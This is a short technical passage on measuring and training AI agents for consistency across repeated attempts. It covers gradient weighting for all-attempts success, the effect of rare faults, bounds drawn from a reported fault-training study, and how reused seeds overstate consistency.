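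$$\nabla_\theta\,p^k=k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

For four attempts, the factor in front is 2.9 at a 90% success rate but only 0.004 at 10%. This training would give most of the weight to tasks the agent nearly always solves and almost none to the hard ones, so it makes more sense late in training than at the start.

Rare faults also matter more when agents are judged on consistency. If a fault ruins 5% of attempts, an otherwise perfect agent still averages 95% success, but it has only a 60% chance of completing ten attempts without a failure.

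Average results can't show whether training with faults makes agents more consistent. Chen and colleagues report that, on retail tasks with faults, the smaller NoisyAgent model averaged 36.4% over four attempts and solved 61.4% of the tasks at least once. It could therefore have solved anywhere from none to 28% of the tasks on all four attempts. For the model trained without faults, the range is from none to 24%.

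Reusing a seed in such a test makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The refund agent that retries half the time has a 0.85⁴, or 52%, chance of succeeding in all four attempts if they are independent. If a shared seed makes the tool's first call either work in all four attempts or fail in all four, the chance rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5⁴, or 72%, because one lucky draw then counts four times.
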